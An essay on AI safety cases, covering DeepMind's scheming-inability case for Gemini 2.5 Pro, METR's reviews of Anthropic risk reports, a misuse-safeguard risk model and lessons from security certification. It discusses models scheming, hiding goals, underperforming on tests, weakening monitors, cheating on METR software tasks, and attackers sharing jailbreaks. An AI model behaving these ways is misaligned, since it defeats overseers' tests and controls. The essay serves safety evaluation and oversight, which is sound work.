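A safety case divides a top-level claim into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. An argument explains why the narrower claims together establish the wider one. For example, a developer might claim that a model can't help a novice make a certain weapon, because every novice needs help with one difficult step and the model can't provide it. Experts could confirm that novices need the help, and tests in which the model fails at that step could show that it can't provide it.

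A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of this structure. For example, if a novice can buy the product of the difficult step ready-made, the model's failure on that step no longer matters, even though the test results are correct. The author has to either answer each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk and explain why that risk is tolerable.

DeepMind distinguishes inability safety cases, which rest on what the model can't do, from control safety cases, which rest on measures that stop people from misusing a capable model. Outside reviewers have examined an inability case from DeepMind and a series of Anthropic risk reports that combine both kinds of argument.

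### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. Let H mean that the model can cause severe harm in this way, S that it is as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and A that it has at least basic situational awareness, or knowledge of its own circumstances. The argument is:

> If H, then both S and A. But either S is false or A is false. Therefore H is false.

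The argument is logically valid, so any fault must be in its premises or in what its terms mean. DeepMind also doesn't need to prove that the model's aims are good, which is much harder.

DeepMind compared a model with employees to argue that it would need stealth. It reasoned that ordinary oversight had stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. It used tests on proxy tasks to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked stealth or awareness.

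*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) describes a review by six outsiders. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

### What was DeepMind claiming?

The reviewers first had trouble working out what the claim meant because DeepMind didn't define "severe harm" in the safety case. Elsewhere it had described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

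It was also unclear which system the claim covered. A language model used in a company usually depends on other software that assembles its prompts, stores its memory and lets it run programs. The reviewers drew up a plausible system with eleven components and concluded that DeepMind had tested only one of them, the language model itself.

The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs products with billions of users, so the possible harm depends heavily on which meaning DeepMind intended.

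DeepMind expected its safety case to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months, but it named no measurable sign that the case had expired. This worried the reviewers because some of the abilities that would undermine the case also make a model more useful. These include planning, awareness of context and a sense of what other people believe, which a developer would be trying to improve during those four months.

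DeepMind's headline claim was broader and more confident than its argument about scheming. DeepMind wrote "almost certainly incapable" in the abstract but "could not" in the headline claim. The reviewers thought the claim was deliberately broad, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, the claim depends heavily on oversight that DeepMind didn't describe.

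### Does severe harm require stealth?

DeepMind supported its central premise with the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for counterexamples. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, causing losses of over $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to an important system made a harmful change without needing stealth, and ordinary checks didn't stop it.

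CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, since Knight Capital's losses fall short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. DeepMind could also reply that both incidents were accidents, while a scheming model has to hide its intentions from people who would stop it. This distinction is fair, but it doesn't justify the premise, because a saboteur who can pass off a harmful change as an ordinary mistake has to deceive only the people who approve that change, and only once. That takes some stealth, but not obviously as much as the most skilled humans have. Google's checks may be better than CrowdStrike's were, but a reader can't tell from the safety case.

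The evidence that severe harm requires situational awareness was also thin. DeepMind called this expert consensus and cited two papers. The reviewers concluded that the papers show at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, not that a model below some "basic" level can't cause severe harm.

### How strong was the test evidence?

The reviewers then considered how well the tests supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks these abilities. For a claim C and evidence E, they compared two probabilities:

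> P(E if C is true) and P(E if C is false).

If the two are nearly equal, the evidence does little to support or undermine the claim. The reviewers graded the evidence in five categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They didn't publish numbers because any estimates would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

The reviewers found moderate confirmation that the model does poorly on the kinds of stealth and situational awareness tasks DeepMind tested, but only weak confirmation that it lacks these abilities in deployment. The second finding was weaker because the tests were narrow, DeepMind hadn't ruled out deliberate underperformance, and the deployed model might have tools and information that the tested one lacked. The two people who did the grading found it a useful discipline but didn't find the grades themselves directly useful.

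DeepMind had itself listed several defeaters, or reasons the safety case might fail, and said the case would still hold in the near future. But it didn't estimate the risks they posed or explain why those risks were acceptable, so a reader who accepts every test result still can't tell how confident to be in the conclusion.

### Was the case only a research exercise?

Some of these criticisms would be unfair if DeepMind never meant to base a decision on the case. The reviewers applied the standards of industries where failures can kill people, and expected records of hazards and numerical targets for reducing risk. Few research papers would meet those standards. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case when deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory, but the model card, a summary published with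 the model, cites the safety case.

The reviewers also praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and for being unusually explicit about its argument and some of the doubts about it. They worried that criticism might discourage other developers from publishing safety cases. Judging developers by the number of faults found in their published cases would penalize the most open ones, because a company that publishes only its conclusion gives reviewers much less to criticize. DeepMind's openness let outsiders find the problem with its central premise.

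### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR had much closer contact with Anthropic than DeepMind's reviewers had with DeepMind. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on an unredacted report, internal documents and conversations with staff. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through harmful actions of their own. METR agreed, but thought Anthropic was too confident about some of its reasons.

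One of those reasons was that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that keeping quiet about a goal, or recognizing a test, might not be a complex task. Training could teach a model to do either without any visible reasoning, and Anthropic's behavioral tests might then miss the problem. METR considered this unlikely for Opus 4, partly because of its limited abilities.

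METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR's assessment depended on. The list covered whether Anthropic had trained the model in ways that could make its written reasoning misleading. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic apparently hadn't known this when it first answered, so a reviewer who accepted that answer would have missed it.

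METR's published review lists 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, down from 6 and 17 in an earlier version. Anthropic had dealt with many of the original issues, though some of those in the published version were new.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. Anthropic relied heavily on freshly generated scenarios, and METR expected models could recognize them as artificial. METR added that it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence was useful by March, but it came too late to support the decision to release the model.

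One route to catastrophe in Anthropic's 2026 report was sabotage inside another AI company that uses Claude. In 2025, Anthropic had said its conclusion depended on no other major developer using Claude on a large scale, because safeguards there might be weaker. METR also found that the 2026 report omitted this condition, although the argument about that route would be much weaker without it. A business deal could therefore have undermined the safety case even if the model stayed the same.

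### Confirmation bias

People who write a safety case usually hope it will succeed, and they may look harder for evidence in its favor than against it. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson suggests countering this confirmation bias by having reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe. DeepMind's reviewers took that approach.

Anthropic based its claim about the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do by itself mainly on a staff survey. The company reported that none of 16 employees believed better software around the model could make it a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three had said this was likely and two had said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after a follow-up, which METR thought might have pressured them.

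The five may have misunderstood the question. But if Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers threatened its conclusion, it could not have caught mistakes in the other direction. Even taken at face value, the survey is weak evidence. If the 16 were a random sample, zero positive answers would be consistent with up to about 17% of all staff giving one. Staff opinion is also an indirect measure of what a model can do.

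In May, METR (2026) published a review of another Anthropic argument, which claimed very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. It judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

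These two examples are too few to establish a pattern, and another error had the opposite effect. Anthropic told METR privately that problems with one experiment had probably made Opus 4.6 look better at secretly completing side tasks than it was. Reviewers who set out to show that a system is unsafe can also be biased. Their work is most useful when the developer can respond to it, as Anthropic did with METR's drafts.

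### What redaction hid

In May, METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. By November this had become the main issue. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this speedup. Anthropic reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in its assessment.

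Anthropic acknowledged in its public August report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

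The public statement was consistent with a factor of 1.97, but a reader would hardly have guessed that the estimate was so close to the threshold. The statement also described only the current speed-up, while the threshold counts expected progress too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

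For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR interviewed staff and saw data on training and on unreleased models. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

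One of those conclusions was that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders have to take METR's word on a question that matters a great deal for forecasting. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders might have read it differently. Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions, since helping competitors speed up could add to the risk being assessed.

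Redaction had been a smaller problem in the earlier reviews. METR judged the 2025 redactions minor, clearly marked and justified on balance, and the five in the Opus 4.6 report had little influence on its conclusions. By November the public could see much less of the most important evidence, although METR itself had much more access.

Anthropic could also veto some of the reviews. It had this power in March 2026, but METR could say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if none appeared. Anthropic still had a veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change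 their conclusions. METR wants to limit Anthropic's control to redactions in future. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, also had authority to request an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz noted that it hadn't done so when the report came out.

More access won't help much if the claims are vague. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because they don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or falsify.

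### A safety case that estimates risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show what a more structured claim could look like. They imagine a developer whose model could help people cause large-scale harm but has safeguards, such as filters and account bans. The top-level claim is that the assistant doesn't add more than a stated amount of risk, T, which could be a number of expected deaths a year. It depends on three narrower claims:

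- The model could push risk above T only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the added risk from that route stays below T.
- The safeguards do stay in place.

To support the claim about added risk, the developer pays skilled testers to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests and records how long they take. It then converts those times into an estimate of harm. Let a be the expected number of attempts a year, D the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds. The annual risk is

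> R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates R with the protected assistant and again with no assistant, using a different p each time. The difference between the two values of R is the risk the assistant adds.

The safeguards affect the calculation by slowing attackers down. Suppose a novice can make Q useful requests a day to an unprotected model, and that getting r requests past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days. Then

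> p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

For example, suppose 60 answers give a novice a 5% chance of success. At two requests a day, getting those answers from an unprotected model takes 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds 20 days, the novice needs 50 days to reach the same 5% chance, and anyone who gives up after 40 days won't reach it.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind this model. The right-hand column gives one way each could make the estimated risk too low.

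| Assumption | How the true risk could be higher |
|---|---|
| Causing large-scale harm takes a novice at least two weeks | Someone succeeds within days, using a few well-chosen answers |
| The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are evenly spread | News of a successful attack encourages others to try |
| Attempts are independent | Attackers share jailbreaks, so one person's work saves time for the rest |
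| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | It also makes successful attacks more damaging |
| Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards | They skip the requests that are hardest to get through and find those answers elsewhere |
| Attackers want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more | They collect everything they need on the one day when a jailbreak works |

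A further calculation covers the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With the example settings that Clymer and colleagues chose, risk took three months to rise above the threshold, because attempts take time. A developer that can fix the problem or restrict access within one month would be fast enough. The simulation assumes that a jailbroken model is as capable as an unprotected one, which is cautious if there is a jailbreak tax. It also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't lead to more attempts, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak is public. Clymer and colleagues say this kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests could cause significant harm, and they leave open the problem of harms that happen too quickly for the developer to respond.

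Much of the evidence in the case is expert judgment about whether the test requests are representative, whether the assumptions are cautious enough, and what values to use for the number of attempts and the damage. Clymer and colleagues call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It is still useful because critics can identify exactly which assumption or value they dispute. For example, someone who expects attackers to share jailbreaks can lower E(r) and see how much the estimated risk rises.

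### Can a safety case include false assumptions?

Clymer and colleagues describe their six assumptions as ones "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". This is reasonable, since any usable model of the world leaves things out. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) use the term "felicitous falsehoods", based on the work of the philosopher Catherine Elgin, for simplifications that are untrue but true enough for their purpose. They want the people responsible for a safety case to search it for simplifications and show that each is true enough for the decision at hand. Barrett and Bloomfield had both worked on the review of DeepMind's case.

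Whether a simplification is accurate enough depends on the decision it informs. DeepMind's safety case assumes that a model either can scheme or can't, but its reviewers noted that the ability could be partial. This hardly matters for a model far below the dangerous level, but it could matter a lot for one that succeeds in one attempt in a hundred if the company runs it thousands of times a day.

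Labeling an assumption a simplification doesn't make it conservative. The misuse case assumes that an attempt takes at least two weeks, which understates the risk if somebody can succeed in one. The developer could correct this by including shorter attempts, but only if it knows that they are possible. The label still helps reviewers find the assumption, so they can work out whether it overstates or understates the risk and how large the error might be.

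Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a hypothetical robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for robots that work alongside people. They used DeepMind's case as a possible component of the company's own. An assumption about oversight that is true enough inside Google may not be at such a company, so the company would have to check it again. They found that looking for such problems led them to change the decision and the system as well as the argument. They also devised tests of whether a decision maker understands the safety case but haven't yet tried them on anyone. They think such tests are needed partly because AI can now generate documents that look coherent, so a company may have a polished safety case that nobody there understands.

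## How can the scope of a safety claim be written down?

DeepMind's reviewers had to decide for themselves what "severe harm" and "internal deployment" meant. Computer security has a standard format meant to prevent such guesswork. Its history shows how much a written scope can clarify and how easily readers can overlook it.

### Threats, assumptions and objectives

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. A developer who wants a certificate writes a document called a security target. It identifies the exact product and lists the threats the product should counter, the security rules its owner imposes, the assumptions about its surroundings, and the objectives that the product and its surroundings must meet. Evaluators then check the product against this document. The developer can base the security target on a protection profile,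 a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product, such as operating systems.

The Common Criteria's current *General model* (2022) defines a threat as consisting of an agent, a harmful action and something worth protecting. The developer can also describe the agent's expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. Every threat, rule and assumption needs at least one objective that addresses it, and every objective in the document must address at least one of them.

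The standard allows assumptions about the product's surroundings but not about its behavior. For example, a developer may assume that the administrators' consoles are in a locked room, but not that the software encrypts files correctly. Evaluators accept the assumptions without testing them, although they may object to unrealistic ones. The certificate therefore means that the product counters the listed threats if the buyer provides the surroundings that the developer assumed.

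The standard doesn't govern how the developer draws up the lists, but it warns that the usefulness of an evaluation depends strongly on the quality of those lists.

### The Windows 2000 certificate

In October 2002, Microsoft's Windows 2000 operating system received a Common Criteria certificate at Evaluation Assurance Level 4, on a scale from 1 to 7. Microsoft's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) is very precise about the product. It names three editions, one service pack, one further fix and eight models of computer. It also lists nine threats and seven assumptions. All seven assumptions come from the NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which the US National Security Agency wrote for general-purpose operating systems. Four of them exclude a lot of ordinary use:

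| Assumption | What it seems to exclude |
|---|---|
| Authorized users cooperate, in a benign environment | An employee who sets out to steal data |
| Administrators are not careless, negligent or hostile | A lazy or malicious administrator |
| Every other system it communicates with has the same management and security rules | The internet |
| The computers are in buildings with controlled access | A laptop on a train |

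The profile's overview likewise describes protection for an "assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" against accidental or casual breaches, and says the profile is not for places that face determined, well-funded attackers.

Jonathan Shapiro, an operating-systems researcher at Johns Hopkins University, put this in plain English in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*: "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail". He also explained that an EAL4 rating means nothing by itself, because it measures confidence that a product meets its requirements, whatever they are. If a customer needs software that paints the screen black, a program that very reliably paints it red could still earn level 4.

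Microsoft's publicity left these conditions out. Its announcement (Microsoft, 2002) said the certificate covered "the broadest set of real-world scenarios yet achieved by any operating system". It mentioned virtual private networks and single sign-on, but not the conditions about cooperative users and single management. In an interview for customers, a Microsoft executive said the certificate provided "a high level of quality security assurance". The Register (2002) did point its readers to the list of assumptions, but nobody seems to have measured how many buyers read that list. A buyer who saw only the announcement had no reason to suspect that the certificate didn't apply to a computer on the internet.

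Shapiro's account is harsh in places, and he was working on a different operating system. He wrote that a level 4 evaluation gives no information about the quality of the software. However, according to the National Information Assurance Partnership's *Common Criteria Evaluation and Validation Scheme Validation Report* (2002), the evaluators ran Microsoft's automated tests on five configurations and added tests of their own. Shapiro also conceded that a more complete profile for operating systems did not exist, so Microsoft may have had nothing better to aim for.

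The official documents disagreed about the users. The validation report describes a "relatively benign environment" as one where all the information is equally sensitive and every user has clearance for that level. It then says that users are not expected to be trustworthy and may try to get around the security controls, which is hard to reconcile with the NSA's assumption that they cooperate. A buyer worried about disloyal employees could have read all the documents without learning whether the certificate covered that threat.

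The profile is also, by its own description, suitable for a "moderate" level of risk. In the mailing-list reply *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) called that word "very unfortunate" and blamed a kind of grade inflation. He thought the people behind the standard had modestly exaggerated its levels because they feared assurance would otherwise look impossibly difficult.

### Where the system is supposed to work

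A security target is mostly about attackers. Developers of automated vehicles also have to consider ordinary driving, so they define an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the vehicle should be able to drive itself, such as on motorways, in daylight and below a certain speed.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes that AI developers also write operational design domains. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risk without one. Most audits of algorithms examine general properties and ignore the conditions of use. Khlaaf also distinguishes between security, which protects a system from its surroundings, and safety, which prevents the system from harming them. A list of attackers deals mainly with security, so a developer who has written one still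 needs to describe the conditions in which the system might do harm without being attacked.

Keeping a chatbot within a declared domain is harder than doing the same for a car. A car can check its speed and location and pull over if it leaves its domain, but a chatbot usually can't tell whether the person asking about drug doses is a nurse. Its developer could declare a domain so wide that it excludes nothing, or a narrow one that users ignore. A declared domain works better for a particular product, such as a coding assistant inside one company, because the operator can enforce it by controlling who has an account and which tools the model can use.

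### What AI developers would have to declare

Several recent proposals apply similar thinking to AI. In *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to begin by stating what their safeguards must achieve, which attackers they considered and what they assumed. Developers then describe the safeguards, collect evidence that they work, plan how to reassess them after release, and explain why all of this is enough. A developer who names the attackers before testing can't easily redefine them after a failure.

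STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, covers tests rather than safeguards, starting with chemical and biological tests. Developers report what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions. This would help in cases like Anthropic's RNA test, where a reader needs the model's time limit and token allowance to interpret its score. But a developer can report a test fully without stating which real-world claim it supports.

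*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three overlapping types of safety claim, which are assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based. These labels can help a reader work out what a claim leaves out. If a developer only asserts that an assistant is safe, the reader has to ask about every condition. If the developer says it is safe as long as it has no internet access, the reader can check whether that constraint holds. If the developer says the model can't write working malware, the reader should ask what tools and help it had in the tests.

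Lee and colleagues also point out that many companies build products on models owned by others, who may update them without notice. Anyone making a safety claim about such a product should therefore name the version of the underlying model and state what happens to the claim when that model changes.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) use "completeness claims" to mark each step in an argument that relies on a complete list of cases. Their example is a safety case for the claim that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It splits this claim into one about conventional attacks and one about novel attacks, which together cover every attack. If the next step divides conventional attackers into criminals, activists and governments, the argument then depends on there being no other attackers who matter, such as disgruntled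 employees. A completeness claim makes that assumption explicit, so a critic can look for the missing group.

Marking these steps also shows how much has to go right. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined a fragment of that safety case with seven parts, all of which had to be true. If the parts are independent and each is true with probability p, the fragment is true with probability

> p⁷.

To be 95% confident in the fragment, the developer needs p to be about 99.3%, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. If a claim depends on fifteen independent assumptions, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 86%. Nobody can calculate this probability without a list of the assumptions, though writing the list doesn't change it.

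Developers can be more confident that a safety claim is true if they weaken it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues contrast the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the weaker claim that the probability of harm above a stated size is no more than a stated percentage.

### DeepMind's claim, rewritten

DeepMind's headline claim ruled out severe harm from "AI model X in deployment Y", even if the model was misaligned. X and Y were placeholders. The table fills them in and adds the other details a reader would need. The threshold for harm comes from *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which chose it for its review. The users and setting are invented, because DeepMind didn't specify them.

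| Part of the claim | DeepMind's headline | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Level of harm | "Severe harm" | One incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties |
| Route to harm | Any | Scheming by the model |
| System boundary | "AI model X" | One dated version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the software, memory, tools and monitors on an attached list |
| Users | Not stated | Research staff at Google DeepMind |
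| Setting | "Deployment Y" | Coding and research tasks, with a person approving each change before it takes effect |
| Period | Not stated | Four months after testing, or until the model, tools, users or tasks change |
| Confidence | "Could not" | Very unlikely |

As a single statement, it reads:

> Scheming by this version of Gemini 2.5 Pro is very unlikely to cause a single incident with losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. This holds even if the model is misaligned, as long as only Google DeepMind research staff use it, with the listed software, for coding and research tasks in which a person approves each change. The claim depends on the six assumptions below and expires four months after testing, or sooner if the model, its tools, its users or their tasks change.

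The phrase "even if misaligned" is worth keeping in the safety claim, although the reviewers call it untestable. Without it, the claim could be true only because the model happened to have good aims.

The assumptions come from DeepMind's argument and the doubts that its reviewers raised:

- Causing this much harm by scheming takes both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness.
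- Staff oversee the model at least as effectively as the company oversees its employees.
- Prompts, memory and tools don't give the model the awareness it lacks, and a series of harmless-looking steps can't take the place of stealth.
- The test tasks measure the abilities that scheming would need, and the pass marks are in the right place.
- The model did its best in the tests.
- Neither this model nor an earlier one has weakened the monitors or the tests.

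The thresholds matter because the model solved some of the challenges. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model family, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 2 of 5 stealth challenges and 2 of 11 on situational awareness. A safety claim based on these results needs an argument that this is too few for the model to be capable of real scheming. The reviewers note that DeepMind described its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary".

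Under the Common Criteria's rule, most items on this list would not count as assumptions. Staff oversight is part of the model's surroundings, so a developer could assume it and leave the company to provide it. Whether the model did its best concerns the product itself, so the developer would need evidence that it did. AI developers should adopt this rule, because without it they could turn the hardest parts of an argument into assumptions and never have to defend them.

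The rewritten claim says far less than the headline. It no longer says anything about:

- people who misuse the model
- a misaligned model that causes harm openly, for instance by persuading staff to go along with it
- ordinary mistakes, such as a coding agent's faulty change that a tired colleague approves and that then takes down a cloud service
- an incident that costs $900 million, or many smaller ones that add up to more
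- the rest of Google
- the public.

The last of these exclusions may be the most important. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, and the model card cites the safety case. A customer could reasonably have read the original headline as a statement about the product they were using, but could not read the rewritten version that way.

DeepMind could cover some of these cases with further arguments instead of excluding them. Judging by the list of assumptions, oversight may be the place to start, because so much depends on it. When Barrett and colleagues reused DeepMind's safety case for their imaginary robotics company, they found that many doubts that would defeat an argument from inability were less serious once the safety case relied mainly on controls. They saw strong reasons to drop the inability argument altogether. A developer that did this would have to describe its controls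 in much more detail than DeepMind did.

### Gaps, unread lists and hints to attackers

No list of assumptions is ever complete. The researchers who proved properties of the WPA2 Wi-Fi protocol left out how phones install keys because it hadn't occurred to them that something could go wrong there.

Leaving out an assumption can matter more than leaving out a user, setting or version. A claim can treat anything missing from its list of users, settings and versions as not covered, so a developer who forgets to mention schools has made no claim about schools. There is no such default for assumptions. If the argument depends on an assumption that nobody noticed, the claim can fail even for the users and settings it names. Completeness claims and outside critics help to find such gaps, but they can't show that none remain.

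Long lists also go unread. The Windows 2000 security target runs to nearly a hundred pages before its appendices, and its assumptions begin on page 13. Shorter documents help, and STREAM comes with a three-page template. But length wasn't the only problem, because the Windows assumptions fill less than two pages. Microsoft also left these conditions out of the announcement of its achievement.

A better remedy is to put the few conditions most likely to change a reader's decision into the headline. "Certified for networks under a single management, with no connection to outside systems" would have fitted easily into Microsoft's first paragraph. DeepMind's reviewers similarly suggest that developers say which parts of their argument they consider weakest. Developers have a commercial reason not to do either, so some of the pressure may have to come from buyers or the law.

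The most serious objection is that a published scope can guide attackers. If a developer announces that it tested its filters only in English, attackers learn that the filters may be weaker in other languages, such as Bengali. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for keeping the details of its threat models private.

Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret, partly answers the objection that publishing the limits of a safety claim helps attackers. Attackers can easily find out for themselves that a filter is weak in Bengali, so leaving it out mainly misleads customers. The developer can also fix the weakness before publishing. This answer is less convincing for details that are hard to discover and slow to change, such as exactly which behavior triggers an alarm.

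For those details, DeepMind's reviewers recommend controlled disclosure. The developer publishes the claim, the structure of the argument and its main assumptions. It also says what evidence it has withheld and what part that evidence plays in the argument, and shows the evidence to trusted reviewers in confidence. DeepMind's reviewers give internal network layouts and the workings of monitors as examples of what a developer might reasonably withhold. The Windows 2000 evaluation took much the same approach, publishing the threats and assumptions but keeping part of the evaluators' technical report and their test plan confidential.

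Confidential review requires the public to trust the reviewers, because it can't check how they read the evidence. METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic showed how serious this problem can be. But the problem comes from withholding evidence, and it doesn't give a developer a reason to withhold the scope as well. For example, a customer can act on "tested only in English" without seeing the test prompts.

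## How can the assumptions behind a claim be tested and monitored?

Writing down an assumption doesn't make it true. Once a developer has listed what a safety claim depends on, somebody still has to check whether each assumption holds and what happens to the claim if it doesn't. A tester can do this in four steps:

1. Name an observation that would show the assumption is false.
2. Repeat the original test with that assumption relaxed and everything else unchanged.
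3. Report how much the result changed.
4. Before release, decide what to do if the assumption fails afterwards.

If nobody can name such an observation, the assumption is too vague to test and the developer should reword it.

METR (2026) changed a single assumption in this way when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated on some tasks. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher estimate is beyond the range where METR considers the test reliable.

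A developer arguing that the model can't handle long projects would prefer the lower figure, 11.3 hours. But a run that ended in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly, so the developer would need another test before relying on that figure.

Relaxing one assumption at a time can miss the effect of relaxing several together. In an invented example, an attack succeeds on 1% of requests under the original conditions, 3% if the attacker gets more attempts, and 4% if the attacker knows how the defense works. Adding both increases to the original 1% gives an estimate of 6% for an attacker with both advantages, but the true figure could be 40%. O'Brien and colleagues found a real case of this kind, in which none of their defenses withstood retraining combined with supplied passages of text. Six assumptions form 15 pairs and 63 combinations in all, so testers should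 start with the ones that a single realistic attacker would break together.

### Three assumptions worked through

The table applies the steps to three assumptions that developers often make. All the numbers in it are illustrative.

| | Attackers make at most 100 attempts per request | A jailbroken model loses at least 25% of its accuracy | Testers elicited nearly all the model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
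| Observation that would refute it | One person or group makes more than 100 attempts, perhaps from several accounts | A working jailbreak costs the model less than 25% | Somebody gets a much higher score from the same model |
| Test | Continue the same attack to 1,000 attempts | Apply the best known jailbreaks on harmless tests and compare with the unprotected model | Raise the computing budget tenfold; separately, let a second team retrain the model |
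| Measure | Share of requests with at least one success after 100 and after 1,000 attempts | Smallest loss from any jailbreak | Gain over the original score |
| Warning level | The share doubles, or a group in the logs reaches 50 attempts | Smallest loss falls below 35% | Gain of more than 5 percentage points |
| Response | Cap attempts across linked accounts within a day; withdraw the claim if the cap isn't working in two weeks | Recalculate the risk as if jailbreaks cost the model nothing | Treat the model as having the dangerous ability until further effort adds less than 1 point |

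The developer can use the account logs to check whether attackers stop at 100 attempts, and the test to measure how much it matters if they don't. If the success rate hardly rises between 100 and 1,000 attempts, the claim barely depends on the limit, and the developer can restate the claim for 1,000 attempts.

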